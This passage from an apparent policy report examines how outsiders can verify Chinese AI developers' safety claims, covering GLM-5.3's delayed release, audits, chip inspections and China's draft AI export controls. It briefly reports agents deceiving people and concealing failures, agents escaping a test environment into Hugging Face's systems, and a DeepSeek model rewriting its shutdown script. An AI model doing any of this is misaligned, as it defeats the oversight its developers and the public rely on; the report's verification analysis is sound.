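These results are enough to reject the claim that two weeks of work made GLM-5.3's weights hard to misuse for hacking, but they don't show that the work achieved nothing. The version from 14 August might have complied with hacking requests even more often, or Z.ai might have reduced dangers that neither tester examined, such as help with biological weapons. Like GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 may also refuse openly malicious requests but not attack tasks, though the testers used different requests.

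The model card released with the weights lists the same scores on three hacking benchmarks, CyberGym, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, that Z.ai announced two weeks earlier. Either the final work left these abilities intact or Z.ai did not repeat the tests afterwards. Either way, there is no published evidence that the delay made the model less capable of hacking.

An outsider could have learned more by sending GLM-5.3 a fixed set of malicious requests through the API in mid-August, then sending the same set to the downloaded model after 28 August and comparing the answers. Z.ai's filters would have complicated the comparison, because refusals through the API might have come from a filter and not from the model. Testers could still save API answers the next time a developer delays releasing a model's weights.

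Z.ai also put a safety condition in the licence. According to KIberblick, a company that sells access to AI models must pass a safety review by Z.ai before using GLM-5.3 commercially if it and its affiliates have more than $10 billion in revenue over 12 months. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The condition might improve safeguards at a few very large cloud providers, but it does not affect smaller hosts, and criminals would ignore it.

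### Why outsiders can't check the rest

Outsiders can't see much of what they would need to check the promise, including Z.ai's test records and the versions of GLM-5.3 that existed before and during the delay. American developers also keep their records and unreleased models private, and their closed models are harder to check than Z.ai's even after release.

It is tempting to treat a lack of published safety results as a sign that a company ran no tests. How strong a sign it is depends on how often companies that do test publish their results. Suppose half of all developers test for dangerous capabilities. If only one in ten of those publishes anything, the chance that a silent company has tested is

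0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 47%,

which is almost the same as before anyone noticed the silence. If nine in ten publish, the chance falls to 9%. Silence is therefore weaker evidence in China, where developers publish safety results for very few models and even CAICT withholds the names of most models it tests. It would mean more if it came from one of the leading American developers, which usually publish safety results with their major models. They also choose what to include, however, so a long report can still omit the most worrying test.

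Open weights create another difficulty because a promise about safeguards may no longer hold once someone retrains the model. This also applies to American open-weight models, but the most capable American models are closed.

Outsiders also lack a public record of incidents. AsiaOne reports that Reuters identified at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents built on Chinese models deceived people, concealed failures or tried to get around restrictions. There was no evidence that any of these agents had escaped its operator's control, as agents at American companies have. In one American case, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems.

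Chinese developers may have avoided such incidents because they control their agents better or give them less freedom. They may also have had incidents that nobody disclosed. The Hugging Face case had a victim outside the company that could speak publicly. If an agent misbehaved entirely inside its developer's network, nobody outside would see it. Chinese rules call for timely reports to the government, but the public doesn't see those reports. American developers can also keep an internal incident quiet if no law requires them to report it, so a low count of known incidents is weak evidence of safety in either country.

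### Access for testers before release

The most direct way to check a claim like Z.ai's is to give outside testers two versions of the model, from before and after the developer's work on its safeguards. The testers would send both the same requests, with the same settings and no filters, and compare the refusal rates.

Such a test doesn't need to be large. If the refusal rate rose from 20% to 50%, a test with 100 requests per version would measure the 30-point difference to within about 13 points. With only 13 requests per version, the margin of error would be about 35 points, and the testers couldn't be sure that the rate had risen at all. They would also have to keep the requests private so that the developer couldn't train the model to refuse only those.

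This kind of access shows testers a model's abilities and weaknesses before competitors know about them, and a tester could leak the weights. A leak would be a serious loss for the developer of a closed model. Z.ai would have risked much less, because it planned to release the weights to everyone two weeks later. It could also have kept the weights on its own machines and let the testers work there.

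Testing before release is the most developed of the four methods described here. UK AISI and CAISI have tested American models before release under voluntary agreements, and they tested Kimi K3 before its weights came out. Political distrust is probably a bigger obstacle than technology. A Chinese developer may not want to show an unreleased model to a US government body, and may prefer Shanghai AI Laboratory or another domestic tester. A foreign government would then have to decide how much to trust that tester.

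Time is another limit, since CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 took longer than Z.ai's whole delay.

### Independent auditors

An auditor examines what the company did as well as how its model behaves. For GLM-5.3, an auditor could read the dated test records, list the problems that Z.ai and its partners found, and trace each one to the intended fix and the test that Z.ai ran afterwards. Interviews with staff could show whether managers had ignored a warning or set the release date in advance. Only an audit would cover all four of Z.ai's claims.

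The auditor would learn sensitive information, including the company's training methods, unrepaired weaknesses and perhaps its customers' data. Financial auditors handle similarly sensitive records under confidentiality rules. The public would see only the auditor's conclusions, and would need to know who paid for the audit and whether the company could block unwelcome findings.

AI safety auditing is less mature than financial auditing because there is no settled standard for which tests are sufficient. Of the cases discussed so far, METR's work inside four American companies comes closest to an audit.

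Z.ai could provide part of the same assurance much more simply by publishing a hash of its safety test results at the start of a delay and the results themselves after the release. It already publishes hashes for unrepaired vulnerabilities. Outsiders could then confirm that the company had not altered the results. An auditor would still be useful because the hash would not prove that the tests were good or that Z.ai had included all of them.

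### Inspections and records from chips

Inspectors who visited a data centre could count the chips, compare serial numbers with purchase records and measure how much electricity the machines use. This would replace much of the guesswork in current estimates of computing power, but it would also expose commercial and political secrets. Chinese companies would be especially reluctant to admit inspectors who might find smuggled chips and report them to the US government. No agreement appears to give foreign inspectors access to China's AI data centres.

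Chip-based records could show what the machines had been doing. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit outlined how such a system might work:

1. From time to time, each chip stores a hash of the model weights it is working on.
2. The developer keeps a record of the training run, including the data, the code and copies of the weights at different stages.
3. Inspectors read the stored hashes from a random sample of chips and check that they match the declared training run.
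4. They repeat short stretches of the training to confirm that the declared data and code really produce those weights.

The sample can be small. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, the number that Z.ai says it uses to serve customers, and secretly uses 2,000 of them for training, about as many as DeepSeek used for V3. If inspectors check 150 chips at random, the chance that they pick at least one of the 2,000 is

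1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 95%.

This works only if the inspectors know about all the chips. A cluster of smuggled chips that the company never declared would not be in the sample.

The hashes reveal almost nothing, but repeating part of the training requires the developer's data and code, which are among its most valuable secrets. Inspectors might do this work on isolated machines at the developer's site. The system is still at the research stage, and it would require chips that a developer cannot easily tamper with. Each country would also have to trust records from chips the other designed, which is a problem now that Chinese developers are moving to Huawei chips.

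Inspections and chip records would not have established whether Z.ai fixed GLM-5.3's safeguards. They are better suited to checking compliance with a limit on large training runs. Even a limit of that kind might not have covered GLM-5.3's improvement, because Z.ai more than doubled the model's ExploitBench score without training a new base model. A rule restricted to the first and usually largest stage of training would not have applied to that change.

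### The China–US dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China have started to discuss such matters directly. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported that month. Officials could use the dialogue to agree on what counts as an incident or which dangers to test for. If an AI agent from one country attacked networks in the other, for example, the channel could help officials find out quickly whether the attack was deliberate.

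Neither appears to include verification. An incident channel depends on what each government knows and is willing to report, and it doesn't give American testers access to Z.ai's records or Chinese testers access to OpenAI's. If a Chinese AI agent damaged an American network, the victim's own evidence would help US officials judge China's explanation. If the agent misbehaved only inside its developer's laboratory, US officials would have no independent evidence and might not hear about the incident.

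## Shrinking access: closed databases and China's draft export controls of October 2026

Assessing Chinese AI from outside depends on what people in China make available, from papers and company records to model weights. Since 2022, foreign researchers have lost access to some of these documents. In October 2026, the Chinese government proposed export controls that could also affect model weights.

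### Databases and official websites

The best-known loss of access was to China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the country's main academic database. In June 2022 the CAC opened a cybersecurity review of CNKI, which held personal information and data on sensitive industries and technology projects. In March 2023 CNKI told foreign universities that it would suspend their access to dissertations, conference proceedings, statistical yearbooks and census data from 1 April. It cited rules on security assessments for data leaving China, which had been in force since September 2022.

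Journal articles stayed available, so the change had little effect on counts of published papers. It matters more to an analyst studying a particular laboratory, because a dissertation may describe equipment and failed experiments that a short article omits.

The CAC relaxed its data rules in March 2024. Data from activities such as academic cooperation no longer needed the security assessment, provided it contained no personal information or "important data". This gave CNKI more freedom to reopen its collections but did not require it to, and no general reopening appears to have followed.

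Company records became harder to access about the same time. By spring 2023, the financial data provider Wind was withholding some company and economic data from foreign users, and many people outside the mainland could no longer open the company databases Qichacha and Tianyancha. Analysts use such records to trace who owns a chip buyer or a data centre. Stock exchange filings in Hong Kong remain public, but they cover only listed companies such as Z.ai and MiniMax.

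Many Chinese government websites, especially local ones, don't load from foreign internet addresses. A researcher abroad often can't tell a deliberate block from a faulty server, so a missing document is weak evidence that the authorities have withdrawn it.

Procurement notices may have become harder to find partly because foreigners were using them for research. In May 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that American think-tank studies based on open Chinese sources, including work by CSET, had helped prompt the restrictions on data. But the notices did not disappear. In 2025 CSET published an analysis of 2,857 AI-related defence contract awards from 2023 and 2024, compared with nearly 350 in its earlier study. The increase doesn't show that access had improved, because the two studies covered different periods and collected notices differently.

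### The risk to people inside China

Foreign analysts who lose access to a database can look for another source, but people in China who supply the missing information may be breaking the law.

China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, requires stricter protection for "important data" and the strictest for "core data", which concerns national security and the foundations of the economy. The revised Counter-Espionage Law of July 2023 extended the definition of espionage beyond state secrets to other documents and data "related to national security and interests". The law doesn't define those interests precisely, so an engineer can't be sure whether a data centre's chip count is covered.

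In the best-known case, the authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American company that investigates firms for its clients, in March 2023 and detained five Chinese employees. They later fined the company about $1.5 million for conducting surveys for foreign clients without approval. Mintz said in March 2025 that all five were free. The case did not concern AI, but anyone who checks a supplier or interviews former staff for a foreign assessor would have reason to fear similar treatment.

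In July 2026 Reuters reported that officials were considering whether to make stealing or leaking Chinese companies' model technology an offence under the National Security Law, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). Foreign assessors can protect their informants by leaving out names and details, but readers then have less to check.

Open cooperation is still possible. Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory publish test results under their own names. People who pass on unpublished information face the greatest danger, and outsiders lack that kind of information most.

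### Announcement No. 48

In Announcement No. 48, published on 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones.

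Across the three fields, the draft prohibits the export of 14 technologies and restricts the export of 26. A ministry spokesperson gave using AI to generate and mutate malicious code as an example of a prohibited technology, and using AI to help find software vulnerabilities as an example of a restricted one.

For large models, the draft would restrict the core technology, including weights, checkpoints (copies saved during training) and methods, if a model meets any one of three tests. Rong Zhihui (荣智慧, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the magazine 南风窗, gives them as:

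- training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- capability at a leading global level, defined as a rank in the top ten

Another set of rules concerns training data and applies to models of any size. A model that a company trains on China's core data and then offers as a service would be a prohibited export, and one trained on important data would be a restricted export. Outsiders can rarely tell whether these rules apply, because developers publish little about their data.

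The draft also sets performance limits for agents. One criterion Rong lists is the ability to coordinate at least 60 agents at once, with at least 85% agreement and in no more than twice the time a single agent takes. A figure such as 85% depends heavily on the tasks, so two testers could classify the same system differently.

The spokesperson said the main question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Customers abroad can therefore keep using a restricted model through an API, a website or an app. A company would need a licence to install the model on a foreign customer's servers. The procedure would be simpler if the company used its own overseas cloud.

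The draft controls exclude technology already in the public domain, for example through an open release or an academic paper. Future open releases would qualify for automatic licences, which the ministry says would be granted almost immediately. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) makes the same distinction between past and future releases. A developer could still publish a model above the thresholds, but the government would have a formal opportunity to intervene.

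### A draft list and a duty already in force

The restrictions are still a proposal. The ministry took comments until 15 November 2026, and no final catalogue appears to have followed by early December. Until one takes effect, a model with 3 trillion parameters does not need an export licence merely because of its size.

Companies do, however, have to register before they export any of the listed technologies. This duty began on 16 October and applies to exports that were already under way. It covers four situations:

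1. A company transfers ownership of the technology abroad.
2. It licenses technology from China for use abroad.
3. A foreign person or company takes over the technology's owner or gains control of it.
4. The ministry specifically demands registration.

The company has to identify itself and the recipient, and state the destination, the technology, its intended use and its expected value. It decides for itself whether it has to register. The ministry's announcement describes no approval step, so companies register to notify officials of an export, not to get permission for it.

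At least two developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, have registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. The report, 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), does not name any models. ChinaTechNews's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) calls the result an "approval", but "registration" is more accurate.

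Developers register their models through an official online system, and the announcement doesn't provide for a public list. Outsiders therefore can't see which models have been registered, how long the process took or whether anyone withdrew. The CAC's register of AI services at least gives them a name and a date.

### Applying the three tests

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 40% more than the limit, so it meets the second test whatever its training compute. It probably doesn't meet the first, since Cunningham's rough estimate of its compute is about a quarter of 10^26 FLOP. With K3's 104 billion active parameters, a developer would need about 160 trillion tokens to reach the limit:

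10^26 ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 1.6 × 10^14.

DeepSeek V4 Pro is below both the compute and parameter limits, but Rong counts it among the world's top ten. The table shows how the tests apply to five models and relies on Rong's judgement for V4 Pro's rank.

| Model | Parameters | Which test it meets | Are the weights public? | Likely position under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Parameters | Yes | The published weights are exempt. |
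| Qwen3.8-Max | Over 2 trillion | Parameters | Yes | The published version is exempt. |
| ERNIE 5.0 | Over 2 trillion | Parameters | No | Transferring the weights abroad needs a licence, but API use does not. |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | Top ten | Yes | The published weights are exempt. |
| Xing4.1-Preview | 285 billion | Possibly top ten | Yes | The published weights are exempt. |

The effect is clearest for Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, because Baidu has not published the model's weights. Baidu would need permission to install the model at a foreign bank, but a foreign tester with an ordinary API account would notice no difference.

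The wording that Rong quotes for the third test, a top-ten place, doesn't specify a ranking, and the result depends heavily on which one is used. Xing4.1-Preview, a model from the state-owned company China Telecom, came joint third for agent work and third for coding in the November results of SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark, according to the technology outlet QbitAI (量子位, *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型*, 2026). Epoch AI or Arena might place it much lower.

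It is also unclear whether one company could hold more than one of the ten places. If each version of a model counts separately, a few American companies could occupy all ten, and no Chinese model would meet the test, however dangerous it was. If each company has only one place, several Chinese developers would probably qualify. A model's rank also falls whenever a competitor releases a better one, so a model restricted in October could be unrestricted by March.

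The two limits are also fixed, so as training methods improve, a model below both in 2027 may be more capable than K3. The spokesperson said that the ministry would remove outdated technologies from the list. To keep controlling dangerous models, it would also have to lower some limits.

The entries on hacking could extend the controls further. The draft restricts AI-assisted vulnerability discovery, which a general coding model such as Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can also do. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) connects the proposal with that model. The draft could hardly affect GLM-5.3's weights, which Z.ai had already published in late August after a two-week delay. The effect on a successor would depend largely on whether officials apply the entry only to specialised tools or also to general models with the same skill.

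### Reasons to publish less

A developer that wants to avoid the controls could stop disclosing how many tokens it used, withhold a closed model's parameter count or keep its best model off public rankings. Each omission would also remove evidence that outsiders use.

Training compute is the easiest to obscure, because outside estimates depend on the number of training tokens. A model with 200 billion active parameters would stay below 10^26 FLOP if trained on 80 trillion tokens and exceed it if trained on 90 trillion, and outsiders could not tell from the downloaded file which figure was right.

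A developer can hide a model's size only if the model is closed, because anyone can count the parameters in published weights. Rankings are harder to avoid, since a tester can buy API access and publish a score without the developer's help. But the developer could offer a weaker version to the public and keep a stronger one for selected customers.

Thresholds can also affect design. A company might stay under the 2-trillion-parameter threshold by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters and spending more on later training. China Telecom kept Xing4.1-Preview below 300 billion parameters, but QbitAI reports that it did so to make the model fast enough for agents that call it many times. Many models just below 2 trillion parameters would be better evidence that the rule was influencing developers.

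If automatic licensing means that an open release needs only a brief form, a developer such as Moonshot has little reason to hide that its next model is over the limit. A company that sells private installations abroad has more reason to, because an ordinary licence could take time and might not be granted. China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) also warns that the proposals could affect foreign companies' access to key technologies.

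So far there is no evidence that the draft has made developers more secretive. Moonshot had already withheld K3's token count in July, three months before the announcement. China Telecom published a 32-page technical report with Xing4.1-Preview and disclosed that it had used 8,192 Huawei Ascend 910C chips. To detect an effect, an assessor would have to compare what the same developers disclosed before and after October 2026 and allow for the secrecy that commercial competition already causes.

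### Will China keep releasing weights?

The draft can be read in two ways. Open releases may largely continue, with the government mainly wanting to know about them and prevent a few dangerous transfers. Or the government may be preparing to keep the best models closed.

Releases so far support the first reading. As Webster notes, observers have predicted since DeepSeek's R1 appeared in January 2025 that Beijing would force Chinese developers to close their models, yet the developers have kept releasing open ones. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in autumn 2026. QbitAI reported the release of Xing4.1-Preview on 29 November, two weeks after comments closed, but that model is far below the size limit, so its release is a weak test of the new policy.

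China's government also gains from open models. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* explains that China can't accumulate as many advanced chips as the United States, so it releases models that developers around the world improve. Open models can also help Chinese chipmakers by making developers less dependent on Nvidia's software. China would lose some of these benefits if its best models were closed, although older open models would keep providing them for a while.

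Official statements also suggest that the government does not intend to stop open releases. The ministry says it wants to encourage open-source AI, and *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites analysts who expect no obstacle to international exchange. These sources have an interest in reassuring foreign customers. The automatic licence is better evidence, because officials who intended to stop open releases would have had little reason to propose it.

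The talks that preceded the draft support the second reading. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, the Ministry of Commerce had been holding closed-door discussions since June 2026 that involved Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The October draft is much closer to light registration, but the government had considered the stricter option only months earlier. Gradient Flow advises users not to take every future release for granted.

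The Manus case shows that Beijing will act against a technology transfer when it considers the stakes high enough. Manus, a company known for its AI agent, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, and Meta announced that December that it would buy the company. Chinese authorities ordered the parties to cancel the deal in April 2026, and Manus confirmed in August that it would remain independent. However, the government's objection to a sale to one American competitor doesn't show that it would object to a public release.

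Analysts at Trivium China, a research firm, say Beijing is balancing three aims: competitive models, limits on security risks, and control. They interpreted Xi Jinping's July speech at the Shanghai AI conference as a sign that China would remain committed to open source while tightening regulation. The draft fits that description well, since it keeps open release easy but requires a licence that officials could later make harder to get.

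For now the first reading has better support. The evidence is weakest for the models that matter most, because the draft's rules have not yet been tested on a Chinese model that is clearly ahead of its open competitors in hacking or biology. Companies may also close models for commercial reasons, as Alibaba apparently did with Qwen 3.6 before any of these rules existed. If a developer stops publishing weights in 2027, outsiders will need evidence beyond the timing to attribute that decision to the government.

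The licence's conditions could also matter. Chinese officials use *kaiyuan* (开源), "open source", for releases that often include only weights. K3 and GLM-5.3 also have special licence terms. Officials could accept such models as open source, as Rong does for K3, or reserve automatic licensing for releases without such terms.

### Testing through an API alone

If the best Chinese models became available only through an API, foreign assessors could still compare answers, run many capability tests and see how the service responds to dangerous requests. The draft does not restrict this kind of access. Assessors would mainly lose the ability to repeat a test exactly, to modify the model and to work without the developer's filters and terms.

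#### Repeating a test

A developer can change the model behind an API without changing the model's name, so a tester who gets different results in July and September can't be sure whether the model changed or one of the tests went wrong.

Sending the same prompts at regular intervals can reveal some changes. But with 200 prompts each time and a refusal rate near 50%, random variation alone can produce a difference of about ten percentage points between rounds, so smaller changes would be easy to miss. Even a large change would not show whether the developer had retrained the model, altered a filter or adjusted a hidden instruction.

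Other laboratories would also struggle to confirm a finding after the developer retired the old version. Yuyuan Tantian similarly defends open releases by arguing that, while training a leading model may take tens of thousands of chips, many more institutions have the resources to test one and reproduce a safety problem.

#### Modifying the model

Testers could no longer remove a model's refusals or retrain it as they liked. Some developers let customers train a model further through an API, but they can reject data designed to weaken its safeguards. Testing through the API would show how well the service resists modification, but not what a thief or a government could do with the weights.

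If nobody outside the company has the weights, ordinary criminals can't modify them either, so the test matters less for judging what criminals could do. It still matters for assessing the risks from theft, misuse by the developer's own staff and any later release.

#### Filters and terms

Without the weights, testers could no longer separate a model's own behaviour from the effect of its filters. For example, when Concordia AI tested how often a DeepSeek model would rewrite its shutdown script, it would have seen only the lower, filtered rate.

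The developer also receives every question, so CAISI could not keep its private tests secret from the company the way it did with DeepSeek V4 Pro. It would have to accept the risk of a leak, use up a fresh set of questions each time, or leave those tests out.

A company can forbid hacking tests in its terms of use, limit the number of requests or close an account that sends many suspicious ones. It can also refuse customers from particular countries or government bodies, so an assessor may have to ask the company whose claims it is checking to cooperate. These are ordinary commercial powers, and American developers have them too.

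Special access before release could replace part of what open weights provide, but the draft may complicate that too. The exemption covers only technology that is already public. If Moonshot sent UK AISI an unreleased checkpoint of a model above the thresholds, it would apparently be licensing restricted technology for use abroad. It is unclear whether automatic licensing would apply to a private transfer for testing. Moonshot could instead let the institute test the checkpoint through an API, or invite its staff to test it on machines in China. Either arrangement would keep the weights in the country, but Moonshot would control what the testers could do with them.
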